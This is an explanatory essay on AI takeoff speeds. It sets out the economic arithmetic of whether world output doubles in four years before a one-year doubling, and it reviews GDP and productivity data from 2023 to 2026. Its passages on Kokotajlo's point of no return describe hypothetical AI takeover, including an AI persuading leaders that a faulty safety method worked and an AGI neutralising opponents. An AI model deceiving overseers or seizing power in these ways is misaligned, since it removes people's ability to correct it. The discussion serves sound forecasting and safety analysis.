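The fifth premise is easy to overlook because a company that earns a lot seems important to the economy. But a company's revenue, the value it creates and its effect on GDP are different amounts. Revenue is what buyers pay. The value created is what the product is worth to buyers, less what it costs to make, and it can be many times the revenue. The effect on GDP is the change in the economy's total output of final goods and services.

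Suppose an AI company earns $100 billion a year from an assistant that businesses buy in place of older software. The businesses cancel software contracts worth the same amount, and their own production stays the same. GDP does not rise, despite the AI company's success. It rises later only if the programmers and computers that the older software companies no longer need produce something else.

Now suppose factories pay the same $100 billion for AI that lets them run their machines overnight. They also buy $50 billion of extra materials and sell households an extra $250 billion of goods. If none of the workers or materials came from other uses, GDP rises by $250 billion. As with flour and bread, the price of the goods already includes the AI fee.

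If ten companies sell equally good AI in the second case, competition may drive the price down until factories pay only $10 billion. The factories still produce the extra goods, so GDP still rises by $250 billion at the old prices. The factories keep the other $90 billion at first, but it goes to their customers if the factories compete too.

| Case | Revenue of AI companies | Revenue of older software companies | Change in GDP |
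|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces older software | +$100 billion | −$100 billion | 0 |
| AI lets factories produce more | +$100 billion | 0 | +$250 billion |
| The same, with many AI sellers | +$10 billion | 0 | +$250 billion |

AI companies' revenue can therefore be high without any economic growth, or low despite a lot of it. Yudkowsky's point that competing AI sellers may earn little of the value they create both supports and weakens his prediction. Fierce competition could keep a large rise in output from showing up in AI companies' accounts, but the rise would still appear in GDP.

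Competition also weakens the third premise. If a developer expects to keep only $10 billion of the $250 billion it makes possible, it will invest much less than the value to society would justify. Patents, secrecy or a technical lead can keep the price high for a while. Christiano said that Nvidia was selling AI chips at about ten times their cost because of its large lead, and predicted that competitors would reduce this margin.

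The two kinds of revenue are easily confused, as in Shulman and Yudkowsky's argument about Amazon. Yudkowsky said that Amazon could not ship ten times as many goods if its warehouse costs fell to a tenth. Shulman replied that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had a lot of market share to gain. That is a good answer about Amazon's profits, but market share comes largely from other shops, as in the first row of the table. The economy would gain from the warehouse workers and buildings that the industry no longer needed, and from any extra goods people bought because prices were lower.

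Shulman put the translation industry at tens of billions of dollars a year and English teaching at more, but thought flawless AI translation could create hundreds of billions in value by making it easier to send work abroad. A company selling it might earn only a small part of that value, and most of the growth would appear in other industries.

Christiano thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars of yearly revenue fairly smoothly as technology companies redirected their existing research. Some of that revenue would probably replace sales of older products. He expected yearly AI revenue to be in the trillions in the years just before takeoff. Even $3 trillion of new output would have been about 3% of world output in 2021. To double world output with $3 trillion of revenue, AI would have had to add more than $30 of output for every dollar its sellers earned.

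Growth in the AI industry itself could close the gap. If the $3 trillion were all new output and doubled every year, it would reach $96 trillion in five years, about as much as the world produced in 2021. But if takeoff came in the second of those years, premises 1 to 4 could all hold without world output doubling first.

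## How the pace of AI progress decides whether output doubles in time

World output could fail to double over four years even if AI improved smoothly and every useful system reached the market. If AI's contribution grows fast enough, it goes from a negligible share of the economy to half or more in less time than the doubling test allows. A 2023 post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, made this point by separating the part of the economy driven by AI from the rest. Its author pictured AI having no major economic effect until it was about to become transformative, so GDP would take off quickly even though the technology had developed slowly.

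### A model with two kinds of output

Christiano replied in the comments with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Hold human output constant at 1, and let AI output, *A*, grow by a factor *g* each year. Total output is 1 + *A* now and 1 + *gA* a year later, so it doubles over the year if

1 + *gA* = 2(1 + *A*), which gives *A* = 1/(*g* − 2)

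The first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches this level. If *g* is 2 or less, it never begins, because AI output at most doubles and human output stays the same.

If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output also reaches 1, making total output 2. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and total output was 1.012, so total output grew by a factor of 1.98 over the four years, just short of doubling. The table shows the same calculation for other growth factors.

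| AI output grows each year by a factor of | AI output when the one-year doubling begins | Rise in total output over the four years before | Growth in each of those years | Four-year doubling first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.9 times | 7%, 17%, 36%, 67% | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1.98 times | 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% | No, narrowly |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 0.6%, 2%, 9%, 33% | No |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.1 times | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 11% | No |

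At a factor of 4, growth averages about 11% a year over the four years. Growth is slower in every earlier four-year period, because it speeds up throughout. The cutoff for output doubling in time is a factor of about 2.97, where *g*^4 × (3 − *g*) = 2. AI progress is equally smooth above and below this cutoff.

Output can fail the test and still grow much faster than normal. If AI output grows 4-fold a year, total output grows by 9% and then 33% in the last two years before the one-year doubling. For AI to add only 3 percentage points in the last of those years, its output would have to grow about 35-fold a year. For Yudkowsky's prediction to hold, then, either AI progress would have to be far more abrupt than it takes to fail the test, or an AI would have to end ordinary life while AI as a whole still produces only a few per cent of output.

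Near the boundary, the result also depends on how people count years. Official figures compare one calendar year with the next, so the first doubling they record can begin up to a year after output first reaches the threshold, which gives output more time to rise beforehand. Counted this way, a factor of 4 would pass the test about half the time, depending only on when in the year AI output reached the threshold.

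### What the model leaves out

Human output does not stay constant. If it grows by 3% a year, total output rises by a factor of 2.2 in the case where AI output triples, so output doubles in time. The boundary then moves to a factor of about 3.2.

Complementarity matters more. AI and people are complements when they produce more together than they would separately, as when a programmer directs several AI agents. If working together adds the square root of AI output, *A*, then total output is 1 + *A* + √*A*. When AI output grows by a factor of 4 each year, the one-year doubling still begins when AI output is 0.5, but total output has by then grown to 2.1 times its level four years earlier. The takeoff that failed the test now passes it, because AI raises total output noticeably while AI output is still small.

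Christiano replied that there is massive complementarity between people and AI at present. One source of it is that AI can do short tasks before it can do long ones, so people and AI have different work to do. He saw perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, but agreed that a slow takeoff would be likely if it wasn't.

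Christiano expected other obstacles to slow takeoff besides the shortage of computing power for experiments. Many AI workers would duplicate each other's efforts, and investment in AI cannot keep growing at its early pace once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The model also assumes that AI's products keep their value, but slow sectors such as housing may prevent this.

He also gave two reasons AI output might accelerate. First, developers might put half of all AI labour into AI research, while only a small minority of people work on it. Progress would then speed up once AI matched the output of millions of people, long before it matched billions. Second, the return to running more AI systems was very small in 2023, and he expected it to rise to at least the return to adding human workers.

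Christiano put the chance of failing the doubling test at 40–50%, up from 30% when he wrote his 2018 essay. Nearly all of the increase came from cases close to the boundary. He put the chance of much more sudden scenarios below 10%, and that estimate had been falling. He was therefore conceding more about the test than about Yudkowsky's view.

Christiano added that the answer might depend on how one values AI research, which GDP records roughly at cost. He thought a fast takeoff would be fairly unlikely if all the work on Earth were valued by its future benefits instead. That may be a better measure of economic change, but no statistical agency publishes it.

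Forecasters were similarly divided. In Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), 221 forecasters gave a 57% chance that the four-year doubling would come first. In Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), 45 forecasters gave a 61% chance that it would. But forecasters on the site gave only a 43% chance that output would double in any four-year period before 2050, the year the first question is due to be settled. The 57% and 43% figures are hard to reconcile, so neither deserves much weight.

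### Why short timelines make the test harder to pass

Kokotajlo expects the test to fail mainly because he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all cognitive work, is only a few years away. Once it exists, he expects world output to double in a year or less. A slow takeoff would require weaker systems to spread widely enough, for long enough, to double output before then. Fast recent progress made him more confident that there would not be enough time for this.

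The arithmetic supports him if the one-year doubling is close. Suppose output has grown by 3% a year until now. The table shows how fast it must grow from today to complete a four-year doubling in time.

| One-year doubling begins in | Growth needed each year until then |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 19% |
| 3 years | 25% |
| 2 years | 37% |
| 1 year | 83% |

In the two-term model, faster AI growth also brings the one-year doubling sooner. In 2023 Christiano guessed that AI revenue was in the billions of dollars and growing perhaps two- to fourfold a year. With AI output of $3 billion that year in a $100 trillion world economy, the one-year doubling would begin about 12 years later if AI output grew 2.5-fold a year, but only 7 years later if it grew fourfold. Someone who expects transformative AI soon should therefore also expect a smaller chance of passing the test.

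Christiano accepted the connection but not the short timeline. He thought transformative AI would most likely arrive in the 2030s, and that people found a slow takeoff hard to picture mainly because they could not imagine transformative AI arriving then instead of in the 2020s. By the 2030s, he argued, AI could be adding trillions of dollars a year without being superintelligent.

Kokotajlo's argument is weak in moving from superintelligence to a one-year doubling, because Binder expected even fully robotic industry to take several years to double for the first time. Superintelligence might therefore produce the four-year doubling itself, with a one-year doubling coming later. World output would then pass the test, but the growth would come too late to warn anyone that superintelligence was near.

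### Growth before full automation in Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how fast output would be growing at various times before AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and firms could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions about computing needs, investment and bottlenecks. The table gives the median doubling times and the equivalent growth rates.

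| Time before AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | Median doubling time of world output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 21.1 years | 3.3% |
| 5 years | 8.4 years | 8.6% |
| 2 years | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 year | 0.7 years | 169% |

Growth is already far above trend five years before full automation, which would contradict the flat-growth prediction. On a smooth curve through Davidson's medians, output grows to about 1.8 times its starting level in the four years before the first one-year doubling, just short of doubling. However, Davidson calculated each median separately, so the curve isn't the path of any one simulation. In one published set of the simulations, the chance of a slow takeoff was 74%.

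These growth rates are probably too high. The model has no delay between developing AI and using it, which inflates them, according to the report. Such a delay is one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for expecting flat growth, so the model's early boom can't count as evidence against him.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post from January 2023, Davidson tried to allow for delays. AI might take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. But if AI did what its makers intended, going from being used in 20% of tasks to being used in more than 95% might take about ten years. If AI did not do what they intended, its impact could rise much more suddenly.

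In his post, Davidson also estimated about a 15% chance of something close to Yudkowsky's prediction. In this scenario, AI's economic impact, excluding its work on AI research, is still below $3 trillion a year when AI first becomes able to disempower humanity. $3 trillion was about 3% of world output, and the gain would be spread over however many years AI took to reach it, so it might hardly show in annual growth.

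Davidson did not go above 15% because $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, given that wages make up about $50 trillion of a $100 trillion world economy. Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower people. Developers also train AI to do useful work and not to seize power. The 15% was among the least certain numbers in the post, but it is high enough to make flat growth a poor guarantee of safety.

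The model also supports Kokotajlo's point about timelines. If AGI is easier to build than Davidson assumed, the gap between partly and fully capable AI is smaller, and companies can cross it faster. Cutting the median computing requirement by a factor of 100,000 raised Davidson's estimate of the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year from about 25% to about 40%.

Some of the model's inputs soon looked out of date, including the date of the "wakeup", when investors recognise AI's value and spending starts to grow much faster. Davidson guessed that this would happen around 2034, but Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* noted in June 2023 that this already seemed far too late. An earlier wakeup would bring the whole sequence forward.

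A later model, *GATE* (2025) from Epoch AI, adds costs for expanding computing power and other capital quickly, so output cannot respond immediately to better AI. Davidson's 2026 paper with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek examines when automated AI research leads to explosive growth. It gives no calendar dates, so it does not replace the doubling times from 2023.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) calculates a much gentler path for rich countries. Growth starts at 2% a year and reaches 7.7% when machines have taken over half of the tasks people now do, 12.1% at three-quarters and 18% at full automation. The transition to full automation takes 15 years, and poorer countries follow ten years later. Even at 18% growth, output takes about four years to double, so it never doubles within one year and the test has no result.

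Both the 15 years and the 18% are assumptions. Latham-Proença took the growth rate from an earlier economic model and acknowledged that automated research could push growth even higher. The gap between this path and Davidson's still shows how much depends on what happens after automation, which isn't determined by the number of tasks AI can do or by how smoothly it progresses.

### The point of no return

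In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, published in December 2020, Kokotajlo argued that the doubling test measures the wrong thing. He cared more about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come when a dangerous system takes over, when a company deploys it or finishes training it, or even earlier.

Faster economic growth and the point of no return each come some time after AI gains a certain set of abilities. Kokotajlo saw little reason to expect the two sets of abilities to arrive together, or the two delays to be equal. Anyone who uses GDP as a warning has to assume that the arrival times and the delays both roughly match.

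He gave several ways people could lose control before AI speeds up the whole economy. To speed up the economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single system costing $1 million a day might be enough to guide a political faction. Factories take years to build, while Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might also gain control without conquest by persuading leaders that a faulty safety method had worked, especially if respected people already believed it had. Rival powers might keep their best AI secret, or AI-made propaganda might leave society unable to deal with the problem.

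The doubling test can then misclassify takeoffs in both directions. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI improves over several years, makes companies rich and alarms the public, but adoption is so slow that growth jumps from 3% to 300%. This counts as fast under the test, although people had plenty of notice. In another, a government takes over the major computing centres and suddenly produces an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output first doubles over four years and the takeoff counts as slow.

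Kokotajlo preferred to define a slow takeoff by what people would experience before the point of no return. He asked whether smaller failures would come first, whether there would be many different AI systems and developers, and whether the public would be worried. These conditions are harder to measure than GDP, but they more directly affect whether anyone could respond.

Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. According to Kokotajlo's later review of the essay, Christiano argued that AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy a system and raise output in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his position. Christiano's argument is strongest for software, which rarely needs a licence or a factory.

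The two men also argued about European colonialism. Kokotajlo pointed out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, although world output did not really take off until around 1850. He thought much of the world had passed the point of no return before growth accelerated.

Christiano replied in the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. He used population as a rough guide to output. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, a population would multiply about 4,000 times in 6,000 years, but the usual estimates for the 6,000 years before the year 1000 are closer to 50 times.

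Kokotajlo replied that growth had exceeded 0.14% in several earlier centuries, but conceded that the case supported him less than he had thought. Christiano then said he would not be surprised by a version of this history at modern speeds, in which US output doubles in 15 years and then in 7, and observers agree that something fundamental has changed only at the end of the second doubling. Both men thus allowed for major upheaval before everyone found the figures convincing, although in Christiano's version output still grows about 10% a year during the upheaval.

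### Past accelerations

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether past accelerations in growth were gradual enough to pass a test of the same form. For every doubling of world output over *n* years, the researchers looked for an earlier doubling over at most 4*n* years, and they found two apparent failures in about 12,000 years.

| Period | Time output took to double | Earlier doubling that the test required |
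|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 6,000 years | None on record within 24,000 years |
| 4000–3000 BC | 1,000 years | None within 4,000 years |

The earlier failure is less certain because records are sparse. At the growth rate just before that period, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double, so a doubling within 24,000 years seems unlikely. The period includes the beginning of farming, around 9000 BC.

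The Industrial Revolution passed the doubling test, so the only precedent for failing it comes from prehistory, where the output figures are mostly guesses. Estimates a thousand years or more apart can also miss both short booms and earlier doublings. If the figures are roughly right, farming brought a fast takeoff by this standard, and the Industrial Revolution brought a slow one.

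## What output and productivity data show from 2023 to 2026

Data up to late 2026 show no acceleration in world output. US growth and productivity look somewhat stronger, partly because building data centres raises GDP whether or not the AI they run is used productively.

### World and US growth

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes the standard estimates of world growth. In October 2026 it estimated growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. In the table, those two numbers and the US forecast for 2026 are from October. All the others are from the *Statistical Appendix* (2026) to the IMF's previous full outlook, published in April.

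| Period | World growth | World growth at market exchange rates | US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–17 average | 3.3% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 3.3% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 2024 | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.3% |

The IMF's main world growth figure weights countries by what their incomes can buy at home, which gives India and China more weight. Using market exchange rates instead gives more weight to the United States, where much of the AI industry is based. Neither column shows a break from the earlier trend after 2022.

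The 2008–17 average is low because it includes the financial crisis. World growth averaged about 3.7% in the 2010s, which is also the average for 2000–19 in the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. From 2023 to 2026, the years after ChatGPT's release, world growth averages 3.3%, slightly less than in the 2010s. US growth averages 2.5% over the same period, against about 2.4% in the 2010s.

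War in the Middle East held growth down in 2026, and it could in principle be hiding a boost from AI. The conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the IMF estimated that the closure would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had rerouted or replaced supplies, and that the actual loss was about 0.3 points. Adding the actual loss back to the 3.1% forecast gives 3.4%, and adding the full 0.9 points gives 4%, a rate the world economy has reached in many years without AI.

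US growth was much faster in the latest quarter than in the yearly figures. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September 2026, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the economy expanded by about 1.1% in those three months.

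One such quarter is weak evidence of a new trend. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts official growth rates that rose from 0.1% in early 2025 to 4% one quarter later, then fell to 0.2% at the end of that year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated growth in the latest quarter at 3.4%, then raised the figure after receiving fuller data on investment and consumer spending. Chinn (2026) noted in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* that forecasting models using incoming data projected 2.9% growth for the last quarter of 2026.

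### Spending on data centres and chips

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. By October 2026, plans for the year added up to as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

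The increase of up to $330 billion puts a rough limit on how much the boom at these four companies can add to growth in 2026. It equals about 1.1% of US GDP, so it could add about 1.1 percentage points to US growth if the companies spent all of it on newly made American goods and services. If they spent 60% of it on imports, the limit would fall to about 0.4 points. World output in 2026 is about $126 trillion, so the limit for world growth is roughly a quarter of a point.

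The true contribution is smaller for several reasons. Soto and colleagues note that the companies' totals include land, and buying land produces nothing. The totals also include spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon, for example, spends heavily on warehouses and deliveries, and servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the plant and equipment it owned at the end of 2025, before depreciation. Some of the extra money pays for higher prices instead of more machines. In October the IMF linked rising goods prices in some rich countries to a rapid rise in memory chip prices.

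There is also an error in the other direction, because big technology companies increasingly lease data centres that others built, and their own capital spending excludes those buildings.

### Why GDP subtracts imported chips

Most of the chips and servers in American data centres come from abroad. GDP measures production within a country, but investment figures count every machine that firms buy, wherever it was made. Statisticians therefore subtract imports so that GDP excludes the foreign machines.

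Suppose a company installs $100 million of servers, $80 million of which came from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $80 million, so US GDP rises by $20 million. Imports are subtracted because GDP counts only domestic production, and the investment figure includes the Taiwanese servers.

The third quarter of 2026 shows how much difference this can make. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8%. They make up about 86% of GDP, so they contributed 0.86 × 5.8 = 5.0 percentage points to growth, yet GDP grew by only 4.3%. Government spending also rose, so trade and changes in inventories must together have subtracted more than 0.7 points. Exports fell and imports rose faster than in the previous quarter, according to BEA, though not all of those imports were for AI.

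To isolate AI equipment, an economist has to choose which imports to subtract. Soto and colleagues calculate the contribution of each category roughly as

contribution to annual growth = share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × growth during the quarter

Their full formula adds a small correction for compounding. They subtract imports of computers and parts. Because trade figures don't separate computers used in data centres from those used in homes, they first multiply the imports by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods.

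Suppose investment in computers is 1% of GDP and grows by 10% in a quarter, while imports of computers and parts are also 1% of GDP and grow by 12%. Suppose also that capital goods make up 60% of the relevant imports.

| Treatment of imports | Calculation | Contribution to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1% × 4 × 10 | +0.40 points |
| Subtract 60% of them | 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.48 | +0.11 points |
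| Subtract all of them | 0.40 − 0.48 | −0.08 points |

If total growth that quarter was 2%, the same data can be used to attribute a fifth of it, a twentieth of it, or a negative share to computers.

### From about zero to most of growth

Published estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US growth in 2025 vary widely. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year, although it was only about 4% of GDP. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI investment contributed basically zero to growth in 2025 because so much of the equipment was imported.

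Furman's and Hatzius's calculations can both be right. Furman did not subtract imports, and his categories include all office computers and payroll software. Growth in that half-year was also low, which makes any single contributor's share look large. Hatzius asked only how much of the AI equipment boom was American production.

Other researchers have counted different kinds of spending as AI investment. Rubinton and Patro, at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, included hardware, software, research and development, and data centres, and compared the result with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Soto and colleagues left out research but included power facilities, which also serve ordinary factories and homes. Some economists extend the spending trend from before 2023 and attribute everything above it to AI, a method that becomes less reliable the further the trend is extended.

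After subtracting imports, Soto and colleagues found that their AI-related categories contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, with software and computers adding the most. The net contribution varied a lot between quarters because surges in imports offset much of the investment in some of them. Subtracting imports seems the most reasonable of the three treatments. On that basis, these categories seem to have made a real contribution to growth but fell well short of accounting for most of it. The result depends heavily on software, which is mostly produced in the US and so has few imports to subtract, but much of that software has nothing to do with AI.

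None of these calculations gives the growth the United States would have had without AI. Furman made this point about his own figure. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have invested more.

The import adjustment hardly matters for world output, because chips imported by the United States count as production in Taiwan. Taiwan's economy grew by 8.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 2.9% in 2008–17. South Korea, which makes most of the world's memory chips, grew by 1.0% in 2025, and the IMF expected 3.3% in 2026, mainly because of foreign demand for semiconductors, according to *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026). But Taiwan produces less than 1% of world output, so its growth in 2025 added only about 0.05 percentage points to world growth.

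The boom is also concentrated in China and the United States, which accounted for more than 75% of net imports of AI computing hardware in 2025 and 57% of the data centres built since 2024, according to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). Investment on this scale can support growth in the countries that take part, but it has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. If the four companies spent $740 billion again in 2027, their spending would add nothing to that year's growth.

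### Productivity since AI came into use

If using AI raises output, the gain should show up in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that nonfarm productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing it grew by only 0.3%. Over the year to that quarter, nonfarm productivity rose by 2.1%, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

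The 3.6% figure came out on 5 November, before GDP was revised upward. The revision should add about 1 point to the quarter's rate. It should also add a quarter of a point to the 2.1% yearly growth figure, if that figure was calculated from the same data.

Growth of 2.1% to 2.4% is close to the US average since the 1940s. It is clearly better than the roughly 1.5% between the financial crisis and the pandemic, but below the nearly 3% of the decade after 1995, when firms were learning to use computers and the internet. A gain of half a point or more over the pre-pandemic pace would be worth a great deal if it lasted, but the economy would still be growing at an unremarkable rate.

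Even that improvement may come more from building AI than from using it. Output per hour rises when workers have more equipment, even if total factor productivity stays the same. The gain is roughly the equipment's share of income times the growth in equipment per hour worked. Computers account for about 3% of US business income in the figures Jones and Tonetti use. If the stock of computers per hour worked grows by 20% a year, it adds 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, compared with 0.3 points if it grows by 10%. A faster build-up of servers could therefore explain a good part of the recent improvement without any faster growth in total factor productivity.

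Measured productivity also tends to jump when demand surges, because firms get more out of the staff and machines they already have. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco therefore adjusts its quarterly productivity series for changes in how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, as well as for the effect of investment. Unadjusted figures tend to overstate underlying productivity growth when demand grows as fast as it did in the third quarter, when private demand rose at a 5.8% rate.

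Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's productivity gains had become visible. He estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade. Revised data had shown fewer jobs than first reported, while output had held up. He thought firms were starting to benefit from earlier reorganisation.

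Later data have weakened this case. Brynjolfsson cited a forecast of 3.7% growth for the last quarter of 2025, but the official figure that Brown charts is 0.2%. The difference lowers output at the end of the year by about 0.9%, but average productivity for 2025 by only about 0.2 points. 2025 may still have been a good year for productivity, but most of the apparent momentum into 2026 came from the error in the forecast.

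The gain is also large compared with how much people were using AI. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of working time. If all workers did the same, AI would have to make them about a third faster during those hours to add the extra 1.3 points, and all of that improvement would have to come in one year. That is possible but a generous assumption, particularly since most of the surveyed firms had seen no effect on productivity. US productivity has also grown by more than 2.7% in some years without help from AI, including during the recovery from the financial crisis.

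### Industries more and less exposed to AI

Comparing industries is a better test of AI's effect than the national total, because interest rates, oil prices and consumer demand affect most industries at once. Soto and colleagues sorted US industries by how much of their work AI could plausibly do.

| Exposure to AI | Industries |
|---|---|
| High | Information, finance, professional and business services |
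| Medium | Manufacturing, wholesale and retail trade, education and health |
| Low | Construction, utilities, transport and warehousing, leisure and hospitality |

Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed industries than in the others since before generative AI, and the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. A widening gap would suggest an effect of AI, for example if productivity growth rose from 2.5% to 3.5% in the exposed industries and stayed at 1% in the rest. The data up to mid-2026 show no such change.

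The comparison could miss some effects. Output is especially hard to measure in consulting, banking and software, so gains there may not appear in the data. If a hospital uses AI to schedule operations, any gain is counted in a medium-exposure industry. The comparison is still fairly strong evidence against a large effect so far, because a large effect should be easiest to see in the industries that use AI most.

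The IMF reached a similar view of the world economy. It treated AI as a boost to demand through investment, and was unsure whether higher productivity would follow. In an optimistic scenario, with more investment and earlier productivity gains than the IMF expects, AI raises world output by 2029 to 0.6% above the main forecast, according to China Securities Journal (中国证券报). That would add 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over three years, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

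### Missing white-collar jobs

Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports on a November 2026 analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US. The analysis found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The researchers named AI as a possible cause.

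The timing is evidence against AI as the main cause, at least at the start. In September 2023, five months into the decline, fewer than 4% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI. Interest rates had risen sharply over the previous year, and technology companies had hired far more people during the pandemic than they turned out to need. AI could have become the main cause later. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects younger workers by slowing hiring, which is the same pattern.

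The missing jobs are about 1% of US employment, so even if AI caused the whole gap, its effect on output would be modest. If AI did all of that work and the people moved to other jobs that paid as well, output would be about 1% higher than otherwise, or perhaps 1.5% allowing for above-average white-collar pay. Over three and a half years, that would add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. If those people were out of work instead, the gain to GDP might be close to zero.

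### What official figures could miss

All of this assumes that the statistics are roughly right. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada, makes the most detailed argument that GDP statistics leave out much of AI's growth. Korinek and McKelvey treat AI as a single industry, whereas official accounts spread it across software, data services and equipment. They estimate that this industry produced about $250 billion in the United States in 2025 and that its output, adjusted for quality, was growing by roughly 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. Korinek is affiliated with Anthropic, though according to Import AI, the research was mostly done before he joined and outside his work there.

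Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains that the $250 billion of computing is part of GDP because people buy and sell it in the market. But measured real output also depends on the prices statisticians record. If a firm spends $1 million on AI in each of two years, and better chips and software let it process ten times as many requests in the second year, measured real output rises tenfold only if statisticians record that the price of a request fell by 90%.

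Korinek and McKelvey attribute the growth to more data centres, more efficient chips and better algorithms, whose effects multiply together. Algorithms contributed the most, and they are also the hardest to capture in a price index because an improvement to an algorithm isn't recorded as a sale.

The amount this would add to GDP depends on how one values a product whose price is falling rapidly. $250 billion is about 0.8% of US GDP. Suppose the industry's share was half that a year earlier, and its real output then rose 27-fold.

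| Prices used to value the extra output | Addition to US growth |
|---|---|
| Last year's prices | 0.4% × 26 = 10.4 points |
| This year's prices | 0.8% × (1 − 1/27) = 0.8 points |
| Prices updated continuously as they fall | 0.6% × ln 27 = 2.0 points |

Valuing AI output at last year's prices overstates the gain, because nobody would have bought 27 times as much AI at those prices, but using this year's prices understates it, because some of the extra use was worth more than its new low price. Official US figures use an average of old and new prices and update it often, so the last row is the closest to their method. By that method, US growth in 2025 would have been about 4% instead of 2.1%.

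That estimate is probably too high. The official figures may already include some of the real growth in AI services. Firms buy much of what these services produce as an input, and that adds to GDP only if the firms produce more with it. The quality adjustment is also debatable, since a model that answers an easy question using far less computing still gives the same answer.

Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to build separate accounts for AI alongside GDP, as some already do for tourism. Such accounts would be a useful measure of the industry, because a 27-fold rise in one year is a large change in AI even if most of it never raises anyone's living standards.

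### How large the omission would have to be

Statisticians could miss a small acceleration much more easily than a large one. The table shows how much output they would be missing if they measured world growth at 3.1% but true growth were higher, starting from world output of $126 trillion.

| True growth | Missing output after one year | As a share of measured output | Share after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
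| 4.1% | $1.2 trillion | 1% | 3% |
| 5% | $2.3 trillion | 1.8% | 6% |
| 10% | $8.5 trillion | 6.7% | 21% |
| 19% | $19 trillion | 15% | 54% |

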